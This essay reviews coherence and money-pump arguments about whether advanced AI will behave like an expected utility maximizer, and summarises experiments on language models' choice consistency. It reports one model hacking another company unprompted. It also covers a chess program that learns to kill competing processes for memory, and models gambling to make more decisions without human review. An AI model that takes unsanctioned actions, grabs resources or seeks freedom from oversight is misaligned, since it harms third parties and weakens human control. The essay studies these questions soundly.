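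This argument requires us to describe the outcomes as the agent sees them. Gustafsson calls an option a souring of another if it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Getting an apple and losing a penny is a souring of getting the apple only if the agent cares about pennies. In a note to the book, he points out that freely losing money is not irrational if you don't prefer having more of it.

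The agent must also be willing to pay something for whatever it prefers, or it could avoid exploitation by never paying. An agent that cares only about whole pennies might refuse to give up even one, so Gustafsson suggests asking it to accept a small chance of losing a penny instead. The trader then profits only some of the time but still risks nothing.

The agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because it may otherwise lose to a better-informed trader just through ignorance. Its preferences must stay the same throughout. Each choice must also depend only on the options the agent can still reach, a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability.

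An agent could try to avoid exploitation by objecting to the specific outcome "an apple with a penny missing, when I could have kept the penny". Gustafsson blocks this with a rule much like Broome's about justifiers, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that rationality does require indifference in this case. The rule has the same drawback as Broome's for anyone investigating an AI system.

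Gustafsson starts from an agent's preferences and works out what it would lose if it were otherwise rational. An investigator sees only the trades and must infer the preferences from them. If a system pays a penny and ends up with the apple it started with, its preferences may be circular, but it may also be indifferent to pennies, want to please the trader, or have learned something between trades. For example, a bookmaker who sells a ticket on a horse and buys it back at a higher price may have avoided a much larger loss if he heard privately, after the sale, that the horse was in excellent form.

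### No theorem about exploitation

Writers on AI risk had often claimed that certain theorems prove an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses the same term for paying to go in circles. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems people cite and found that none proves the claim.

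| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they meet the four conditions | it doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | a similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | it doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | an agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | they restrict beliefs, not preferences |
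| Cox's theorem | degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | it concerns only beliefs |
| complete class theorem | a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that exclude no possible circumstances | it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley argues that Omohundro overlooked both completeness and continuity in that derivation.

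Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about the agent that may be false. Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, no expected utility function represents them. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. His argument against strict cycles doesn't, so the agent with the fruit is exploitable even if it can't compare apples with anything else.

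### The egg and the album

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always picks something when it has to choose, because there are two ways to have no preference between a pair of options. One is indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, and a dollar is added to one, you will take that one. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. You may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg might still not make you prefer it.

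An investigator could look for preference gaps in a system's choices. If the system picks the egg about half the time, and still does so when she adds a dollar to either option, the pattern suggests a preference gap more than indifference.

The standard money pump against such an agent comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let $A$ be the egg and a dollar, $A^-$ the egg alone, and $B$ the album. The agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has a gap between $B$ and each of them:

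$$A \succ A^-, \qquad A \parallel B, \qquad B \parallel A^-$$

The agent starts with the egg and the dollar.

1. A trader offers the album for them. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the album, so it may accept again.

If it accepts both offers, it has given away a dollar for nothing. An agent that tosses a coin whenever its preferences don't settle a choice will accept both a quarter of the time. But its preferences never require it to accept, whereas the agent with circular preferences had to pay.

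Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never taking an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. The agent has given up the egg and the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album. According to Thornley, the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness.

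Thornley proves that the policy won't force an agent to take something it likes less, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can look ahead. Suppose the agent can take $X$ now or go on to a choice between $Y$ and $Z$. The policy forces it to take the worse option only if it forbids $Y$ for being worse than $X$ and leaves the agent with $Z$, which is worse than $Y$. But then $Y$ and $Z$ are both worse than $X$, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken $X$.

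An agent without that foresight can be left with no permitted option. If it turns down $10 for a sealed box and the box offers a choice between $8 and $5, the policy forbids both. Thornley would attribute this to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

### Objections to the policy

The policy conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability. Two agents with the same preferences might both hold the album and be offered the egg alone. If one of them had earlier turned down the egg and a dollar, it must refuse, while the other may accept. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent considers only what it can still get, and he argues against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. But Thornley wants to know what advanced AI will do, and a program can keep a list of the options it has refused. It would become vulnerable again if someone erased the list.

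In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one commenter objects that the theorems are real and do apply to agents with a certain kind of coherence. Thornley doesn't dispute either point, but denies that the theorems support the claim people make with them. The commenter also thinks Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of constructing exploitation arguments. This is a fair demand if someone has another kind of argument in mind, but a new series of trades wouldn't be enough, because Thornley's policy already covers every money pump for completeness.

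Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an AI behaves, not how it decides. He doesn't develop the point, but the example of the egg and the album suggests why he might be right. Within this one series of trades, an agent that swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and then refuses the egg alone, acts exactly like someone with a complete ranking that puts the album first, the egg and the dollar second, and the egg alone last.

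A second series could break the fit. Suppose the agent starts with the album and a dollar, swaps them for the egg, and keeps the egg. If more money is always better, a utility function that fits both series would need

$$u(B) \ge u(A) > u(A^-) \ge u(B^+) > u(B)$$

where $B^+$ is the album and a dollar. That is impossible, although the agent didn't pursue a dominated strategy in either series. Whether it would behave this way depends on how long it keeps its list. If it still remembers turning down the egg and the dollar, the policy forbids taking the egg alone in the second series. An agent with a permanent list would gradually fill in its own gaps, and its choices would look more and more like those of an agent with a complete ranking. An agent that starts a new list for each series could keep its gaps indefinitely.

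A system that never loses may have no utility function. An investigator can sometimes discover this, but only by comparing several series, not by trying to exploit the system in a single one.

### Would a capable system avoid exploitation?

Bales rejects all three premises of the argument that advanced AI will usefully resemble an expected utility maximizer. He challenges the premise that violating any of the four conditions makes an agent exploitable by pointing out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than take any risk of C, however small, to get A. This agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and would pay the same to avoid a risk of 0.01% or less. That may seem unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a lower risk for its penny.

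The premise that highly capable AI won't be exploitable seems more plausible, since developers work hard to make their systems competent. Bales replies with the example of a company board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking can be consistent, but if they vote on two plans at a time, the board's preferences are circular. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, so either the danger of exploitation is small in practice or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

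Exploiting a system's preferences is also harder than it looks in the examples. Somebody has to know the preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. If the circle involves a rare mineral, only people with access to that mineral can exploit the circle. People who take advantage of others usually rely on force, false information or superior knowledge, which work just as well on someone with coherent preferences. For example, an AI that satisfied all four conditions could still lose its money to a better stock trader.

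Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks. An AI could put the effort of making its preferences coherent into understanding the stock market instead. Maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if a system represents the world in much detail. Bales also considers an AI with circular preferences that helps to train its successor. To be coherent, the successor must lack at least one of the AI's preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, although the AI prefers C to A.

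Bales draws a weaker conclusion, that pressure to be competent will push AI systems toward behavior that is hard to exploit, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where someone might actually exploit them. If that is right, a system's success in resisting a familiar money pump may be better evidence about its training than about its preferences in general.

Bales objects to the last premise, that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps us predict it, for the same reason as Shah. He thinks this knowledge helps only if we have independent reasons to narrow down which utility functions the AI might have, for example because we expect its utility function to be fairly simple.

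### Telling the cases apart

Agents with and without goals can both lose in a series of trades, and both can avoid losing.

| | Pays to go around in a circle | Never loses in a series of trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a goal** | a traveler who buys a round trip to see Paris | a shopper with a fixed ranking, or an agent that follows Thornley's policy |
| **Has no goal** | a program that accepts every offer | a program that refuses every offer |

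An investigator who treats resistance to exploitation as the sign of a goal will wrongly attribute a goal to the program that refuses every offer and will miss the traveler's goal.

Further offers can separate some of these cases. We can test whether an agent values the circle by describing the whole series of trades and offering it as a package. The traveler will buy a round trip. An agent that merely has circular preferences among fruits will see that the package leaves it with the same apple and three fewer pennies, and if it cares about pennies and nothing else about the trades, it will decline. A program that accepts every offer will buy the package, but it will also hand over three pennies for nothing, which the traveler won't do.

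We can expose the program that refuses every offer by changing what it starts with. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) studies agents that care only about the state of the world at some final time, in an environment without chance. It proves that some policies aren't optimal for any such agent, unless the agent values all final states equally. For example, suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal only if the current state is at least as good as all the others. Since the agent would stay in any state, its policy is optimal only if all states are equally good.

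We can test the program by giving it an apple in one run, a pear in another and a quince in a third, and offering to trade for the other fruits each time. If it always keeps what it has, no strict ranking of the fruits fits its behavior. It might still be indifferent between them or have gaps in its preferences, so we also offer it the same fruit with a penny added. If it refuses that too, it isn't trying to end up with more pennies.

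This shows only that the program isn't pursuing any of the final holdings we offered. It might have a preference about the process, such as never dealing with traders, and refusing to trade would satisfy that preference. The theorem rules out behavior only because it assumes the agent cares about final states.

### Incentives to become coherent

Coherence might still matter as a force that changes systems over time, as Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts essay that describes the traveler to Paris. She accepts that any behavior fits some utility function but denies that coherence therefore has no effect on behavior. If a system's actual preferences and beliefs conflict, there is a reason to change them, even if some utility function fits its behavior.

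She compares two cars parked in their driveways. The couple in one are happily chatting. The couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and neither will let the other drive. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and leave.

In her machine example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. We could explain this by supposing that it enjoys talking to the sales program. But if it really wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change.

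Grace identifies three ways this could happen. A system might reform its own preferences, its makers might correct or select it, or more coherent systems might outcompete it. She expects the result to resemble the original system. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding dolphins. Because it stops wasting balls, it also gets more of what it already wanted, and so becomes more goal-directed.

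She argues that the force can't be overwhelming, since people still violate independence in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. She also isn't sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. Some odd preferences give a system no internal reason to change. A system that trades fifteen blue balls for a red ball on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent if it cares about Tuesdays. Its owner may still want to change it after refusing to buy a red ball for $13 and finding that the system has bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday.

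In the discussion of AI Impacts' essay, Shah agreed that this explains how a weakly goal-directed system might become strongly goal-directed. He thought the step from being intelligent to being even weakly goal-directed was less well supported. Grace's argument doesn't establish that step, and she suspected that the force disappears when a system isn't goal-directed at all. So the argument gives us some reason to expect a system's goals to become more pronounced, but it doesn't help us find out whether the system has any.

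### Training on results

In 2026, Yudkowsky defended the coherence argument in a comment under Shah's essay. He argued that when a system learns by reinforcement and is graded on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles waste effort and get worse grades, so training removes them. He said training would also remove an overwhelming preference for histories with circular trades in them, in response to the possible objection that the system might have one. As an example of the result, he cited the incident described in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), in which a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another company on its own.

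Suppose a parcel robot is trained with a score that gives it 10 points for each delivery and takes away 1 point for each corridor it uses. A direct trip through two corridors scores 8, and a trip with a loop of four extra corridors scores 4. Training keeps the changes that raise the score, so the loop disappears however strongly the robot prefers it.

In one reply to Yudkowsky, the author argues that the case for danger needs both a reason to think the system cares about outcomes and the claim that a highly competent system that does will seek resources and protect itself. On this reading, Shah had shown only that the argument needs the first part, since a system could just as well want to act at random without planning. Training a system on the later results of its actions can supply that reason, and the author notes that developers already do this. He or she strongly expects powerful AI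 to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but points out that no theorem guarantees it.

Other commenters disputed whether this still counts as a coherence argument. Whatever it is called, the claim that developers will go on grading systems by results is a prediction about people, and Shah had said from the start that the case for goal-directed AI should rest on facts of that kind. He later wrote in a reply to Kosoy's review that he had come to take reinforcement learning with large neural networks more seriously as a route to very capable AI. This made him think goal-directed systems were more likely than he had before, although he didn't think it was clear that such training produces them.

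The same discussion includes an example about competition, in which a class of teenagers trades in a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending up with the most play money, and they trade only to make the prices show numbers they find funny. Anyone who wanted the money could easily take it from them. A commenter replies that the teenagers therefore wouldn't influence prices for long, because they would run out of money and the coherent traders would take over. Both points seem right. The market ends up looking coherent, but the teenagers still don't want money, and they may have had the fun they wanted.

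Training differs from the market because it changes the system itself. This makes Yudkowsky's argument stronger than the older ones, and it is a good reason to expect systems trained on results to be effective at producing them. But training removes only the preferences that lower the score. If the east and west corridors are equally long, a robot that insists on the east corridor scores 8 on every trip, just like a robot that doesn't care. Training exerts no pressure on that preference, or on what the robot would do in situations that never came up. And if the developers also deduct points for pushing past people, training can favor a preference about process.

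An investigator who knows how a system was trained therefore has a better starting point than one who sees only its trades. She can expect the system to avoid waste on tasks like those it trained on, and can look for preferences that training did not affect. For example, she could lengthen the east corridor after the robot's training ends and see whether the robot changes its route. She also needs to find out which result the robot learned to pursue, because it would have earned the same points for a parcel on the desk as for a signal from the desk's scanner.

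Training on results can also produce behavior that looks like the pursuit of resources without any such aim. A thought experiment in the comments on Shah's essay concerns a chess program that learns how widely to search for moves. On some computers, the operating system shuts down other programs when memory runs out. If the chess program happens to search very widely early in a game, it may trigger this, get more memory, and play better afterwards. Training on wins would then reinforce the early search. The program would in effect be shutting down the programs that compete with it for memory, without representing them at all. An investigator could test this by running it on a computer with no other programs. If it still fills the memory early in the game, even though this no longer frees any, she has probably found a habit that training rewarded rather than a plan to get more memory.

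## What choice tests on language models have found

Most tests of coherence in language models check whether some utility function fits a model's answers. A good fit means little unless we know what the experimenters counted as an outcome, because the model may have been responding to something they left out, such as the order of the options or a role it had to play. A simple rule might also have fit the answers just as well as the utility function did.

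### Budgets for GPT-3.5

An early example is Chen and colleagues' 2023 study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. According to Andrews, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in four domains (risk, time, social preferences and food). The model's efficiency index averaged more than 0.997 in every domain, which is almost perfect and higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

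People are often much less consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, use data from an experiment in which 154 people each chose portfolios from 50 budgets with three assets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP throughout, and the average index was 0.870. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different goods and budgets, but GPT-3.5 was clearly very consistent.

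Chen and colleagues described each outcome by the amounts of two goods. Under that description, a program that spends half its budget on each good would score a perfect 1 in all four domains. A score of 0.997 is therefore good evidence against random spending, but not against a fixed rule for dividing money. Andrews thinks the tests were powerful enough for their purpose, but notes that they used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, so much more demanding tests are possible.

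Even a long record with more goods can be perfectly consistent without any aim producing it. Aguiar and Kashaev created 50,000 artificial shoppers to train a forecasting program. Each shopper makes 50 purchases of three goods. A computer draws each purchase at random and keeps it only if it doesn't contradict the earlier ones. These shoppers satisfy GARP, so some utility function fits each of them, but the procedure never ranks one bundle above another.

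Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen, who found that GARP compliance fell substantially when the prompt gave the model a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that batch, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

This approach is reasonable, but it in effect treats each role as a separate agent. It suits an investigator who wants a reliable assistant for one job. An investigator who fears that a model has a goal of its own should also compare the model's choices across roles, because such a goal would presumably affect its choices in many of them.

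### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a much broader list of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

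They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the model picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 1/2 each, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

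Larger models fit this formula better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled formed a circle, compared with 25% for coin flips. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

A lack of circular preferences isn't enough to show that a model has values. A program that always picked the shorter description would have no circular preferences either, ties aside, and nobody would say it had values. But Mazeika and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with typos, with different phrasings and option labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering tasks, and the utilities stayed much the same. A preference for short descriptions would be unlikely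 to survive translation into Korean, so the models must have been responding to something about what the descriptions mean.

A model could still pass these tests by following a rule about what the options mean. For example, it might have learned from its training text which outcomes people tend to welcome, and pick the more welcome one whenever someone asks. Its answers would be transitive and would stay the same when the questions were translated. Whether this counts as having values depends largely on what the model does when it isn't asked to compare outcomes.

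The wording of a question can matter more than these checks suggest. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices between numbers of lives in different countries that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny favoring any country if asked outright. A person who answered this way might be hiding a prejudice, but with a model it is at least as plausible that the two questions trigger different habits of answering. The forced choices don't show which habit would govern the model's actions.

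A model's ranking can also change greatly with the role it is assigned. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The ranking a model gives without an assigned role may belong to the helpful character its developers trained it to play, and we can't tell from a good fit whether the model would keep that ranking in another character.

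Mazeika and colleagues also found that models sometimes choose by position. For some pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". As evidence, they show that the utility function predicts other choices much better if they average over both orders, which counts "always A" as an even split between the two outcomes.

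Averaging would improve the predictions for other reasons too. A model that answered "A" whenever it found two outcomes hard to compare would produce the same data, but it would have a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Adding a small sum of money to the parrot would help to distinguish a gap from indifference, as adding a dollar to the egg does. Without this test, the method records every gap as a tie, so it can't show whether a model's preferences are complete.

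### Portfolios and the position of the options

The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied position more closely in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They tested twelve models, seven of them open models whose internal scores for each answer they could read directly. Every option was an investment portfolio with a stated expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

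Buchanan and Foster scored the answers on six properties, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Property | What a perfect score requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the model always answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | the model picks each of two identical portfolios equally often | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | the model favors a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
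| Transitivity | the model's choices between pairs never form a circle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | the model passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence | a third portfolio worse than both others leaves their relative odds unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The completeness score here measures how well a model keeps to the answer format, rather than completeness in the usual sense of being able to rank any two portfolios. Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest score because it gave about a quarter of its probability to answers other than the labels.

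A simple rule would get full marks on all six properties. It could subtract a fifth of the risk from the return, pick the portfolio with the higher result, and flip a coin if the results are equal. Such mean-risk formulas are standard in finance textbooks, so the perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity are weak evidence that the models have goals. The low scores are more informative because they show that the models weren't following such a rule exactly.

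The reflexivity scores come from menus with two identical portfolios. Most models strongly favored one label, and six of the seven open models favored the first. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, which means it picked the same label about 99.95% of the time.

These scores exaggerate the differences between models because they depend on how decisive a model is. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly each model's odds respond to an extra percentage point of return, which lets us convert the scores into units of return. Qwen 3 14B's position bias is worth roughly 12 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity score, 0.836, but its bias is still worth about 8.5 points. Its score is better mainly because nothing affects its choices very much.

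For independence, the conversion reverses the order. Gemma 4 has the lowest published score and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, but the useless third portfolio shifted Gemma's comparison by the equivalent of about 1.8 points of return and Llama's by about 4.1. Anyone who went by the published scores alone would wrongly conclude that Gemma is more sensitive to irrelevant options than Llama.

Buchanan and Foster correct for position bias by presenting each menu in both orders and averaging the results. They argue that the bias does no economic harm, because it decides the choice only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so. That may be right, but a perfect monotonicity score doesn't establish it. The score uses the averages, so a model could in principle pick the worse portfolio whenever it came first and still score a perfect 1.

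An option's position seems easy to rule out as part of the outcome, since an investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. The third portfolio is a little harder to rule out, because a model might take a bad portfolio as a hint about what is normal in this market, much as Luce and Raiffa's diner learned from the frog's legs that the restaurant was a good one. But the prompt states the return and risk of every option, so the third portfolio adds little information. Buchanan and Foster also find that what changes is mostly the strength of a model's preference and that its ranking stays fairly stable, whereas the polite dinner guest changed what he took.

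Every model was risk-averse, but to different degrees. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Qwen 3 8B would favor the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 8B the safer one.

Buchanan and Foster also changed Llama 3.1 8B's attitude to risk by fine-tuning it on choices that followed a formula with a chosen degree of risk aversion. Its new choices closely matched the target. Developers can therefore make a model's choices fit a particular utility function without giving it any reason to seek money outside the test questions.

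### Expected value as a procedure

In newer models, the simple rule seems to be calculating expected value. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely prizes. In the basic version, the gamble paid either 20 tokens, a made-up currency, or nothing. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced every choice 50 times. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the safe option. A model that maximizes expected tokens, and takes the safe option when the two are equal, switches at about 9.5.

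OpenAI's full-size models moved toward that figure over time. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The newer models were also less sensitive to how the researchers put the question. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four leading models with 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed, but Claude Opus 5 was much less stable. Reversing the order of the options moved its switching point by 0.95 tokens, and presenting the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.46.

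Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends have the same cause. A model that calculates an expected value gets the same answer however someone phrases the question, so it will look stable and risk-neutral even if it has no lasting attitude to risk. Consistent with this, earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for instance by letting them write out their reasoning.

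The explanation seems slightly too narrow, as Mikaelson and colleagues themselves found. When the low outcome was a definite disaster, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, models often avoided the gamble, and rewording the scenario barely changed their choices. Cautious choices were much easier to shift when a low outcome just meant less of something, such as revenue. The stable models may therefore be applying whichever single rule the situation suggests, such as maximizing expected value for bare gambles and never risking a closure for bridges.

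Mikaelson and colleagues first measured each model's response to gambles without a story, to see how far the numbers alone explained its choices. They then tested 21 other conditions, in which the tokens belonged to someone or had consequences, or the gamble was part of a realistic decision about medicine, farming or an AI system's computing power. The story changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 conditions, GPT-4o in 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 and DeepSeek V3 in 5. It changed their successors' choices in at most one condition, an investment decision for a pension fund.

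The older models had usually calculated the expected values too. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that departed from the higher expected value. In most model families, at least 93% of these replies stated an expected value, and that value was rarely wrong. The older models more often chose against it because of the story. Among GPT's choices that followed expected value, the share whose reasoning never engaged with the story rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one. Written reasoning isn't always a model's real reason, but here it is consistent with the choices.

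So a learned textbook procedure can account for most of the new consistency, but not all of it, because the same models become more cautious as the stakes rise. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral toward a gamble with an expected value of $10, but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid one worth $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share given up rose from about 10% to 24% between the same stakes. An investigator who tested only small sums would have predicted the models' choices over large sums badly.

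Another variation was to change who would get the tokens. If the amount is all that matters, this should make no difference.

| Model | Switching point for itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. Most people would say that risking someone else's tokens is a different act from risking your own. Describing the outcomes only as amounts of tokens could make these models look inconsistent, but it leaves out that difference, which may matter. A model could have picked up this caution from human writing, in which people are often more careful with what belongs to others.

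The clearest process preference appears in a scenario about an AI system's own freedom. The safe option allows the model to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review. The gamble allows it either 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus 5 noted that the gamble had the higher expected value but took the safe option. It wrote that oversight catches its errors and that it shouldn't gain more freedom by winning a bet. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated freedom as a quantity to maximize and chose the gamble even when the safe option allowed 34 decisions.

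Opus 5 looks strongly averse to risk on a scale that measures only how many decisions the model may make alone. Opus 5 says it cares about how an AI system comes to have more freedom. Both descriptions fit the same choice, but they predict different behavior if people offer the model more freedom after a long record of good decisions.

Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, because it refused to choose so often. It refused every decision about its own tokens. In the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the safe option came first. A principled objection wouldn't depend on the order of the options. The refusals came from a safety filter and included no explanation, so they may reflect the filter more than the model's preferences.

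### Do the models choose in circles?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that the way language models work guarantees circular preferences. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and produces its answer from those probabilities. When asked to choose between two actions, it picks the likelier answer, which isn't the same as picking the more valuable action.

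In Goldstein's example, a model is uncertain how to rank three actions and spreads its probability over four rankings.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Rankings that put A before B have a total probability of 0.6, so the model picks A over B. For the same reason, it picks B over C and C over A. Each ranking is consistent, but the answers form a circle, as the company board's votes did when its members compared two plans at a time. If the model draws its answers at random according to these probabilities instead of always giving the most likely one, three answers form a circle 28% of the time.

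The argument has two important assumptions. The first is that the model's probabilities are consistent with the meaning of the questions, so all three answers reflect the same uncertainty about rankings. Goldstein considers this a requirement of ideal rationality. The second is that the model spreads its probability widely enough across rankings. If one ranking has a probability above one half, a model that always gives the most likely answer will agree with that ranking on every pair, so its answers will not form a circle.

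Goldstein expects the second assumption to hold no matter how much computing power developers use, because a model that predicts text will never become certain of one next word. But models come close to certainty on the simple choices researchers have tested. When Mikaelson and colleagues repeated identical questions, the switching point varied by only 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.03 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol.

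Language models rarely have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found these circles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models of 2025. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models and found no circles in four of them. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest rate, with circles in about one of every seven triples that could reveal one. These results don't support the claim that current models are bound to have circular preferences, though some occasionally do choose in circles.

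These tests may be too easy, however, because a formula can easily rank portfolios described by two numbers. Goldstein's argument would have a better chance with three apartments that differ in rent, size and commuting time, where each apartment beats one of the others on two of the three features. Other tests have been less favorable to the models. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and much better results from models that reasoned longer.

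### From separate answers to trades

A circle among separate answers doesn't show that anyone could take a model's money. Buchanan and Foster put each question in a fresh session, so the model's earlier choices weren't in its input. Goldstein points out that circles are no longer guaranteed within a single conversation, because the earlier answers become part of the text the model continues from. If that text includes the model paying to move from C to B and then from B to A, the model might refuse to pay to go back to C. It would then behave much like an agent that follows Thornley's policy.

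Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps from models' intransitive rankings and sets of losing bets from their inconsistent probabilities, and found that the models could be exploited. Mazeika and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Mikaelson and colleagues asked models for choices but didn't have them trade away what they held. To find out whether a loss comes from a model's preferences or from its lack of memory, an experimenter could offer the same trades twice, once in separate conversations and once in a single conversation. If the model lost money only in the separate conversations, that would suggest it lost because it couldn't remember its earlier trades.

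In Goldstein's example of a set of losing bets, two events can't both happen. The model puts the chance of the first at 30%, the second at 40%, and either one at 30%, and it will buy or sell bets at those prices. A trader sells it a bet that pays $100 if the first event happens for $30, and a bet that pays $100 if the second happens for $40. The trader then pays the model $30 for a bet that pays $100 if either event happens. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, so the model loses $40.

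Andrews proposes to score such inconsistencies in the stated probabilities by the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. Here that is $40 on stakes of $300, or about 13 cents per dollar. The score is easy to calculate because nobody has to wait to see which event happens.

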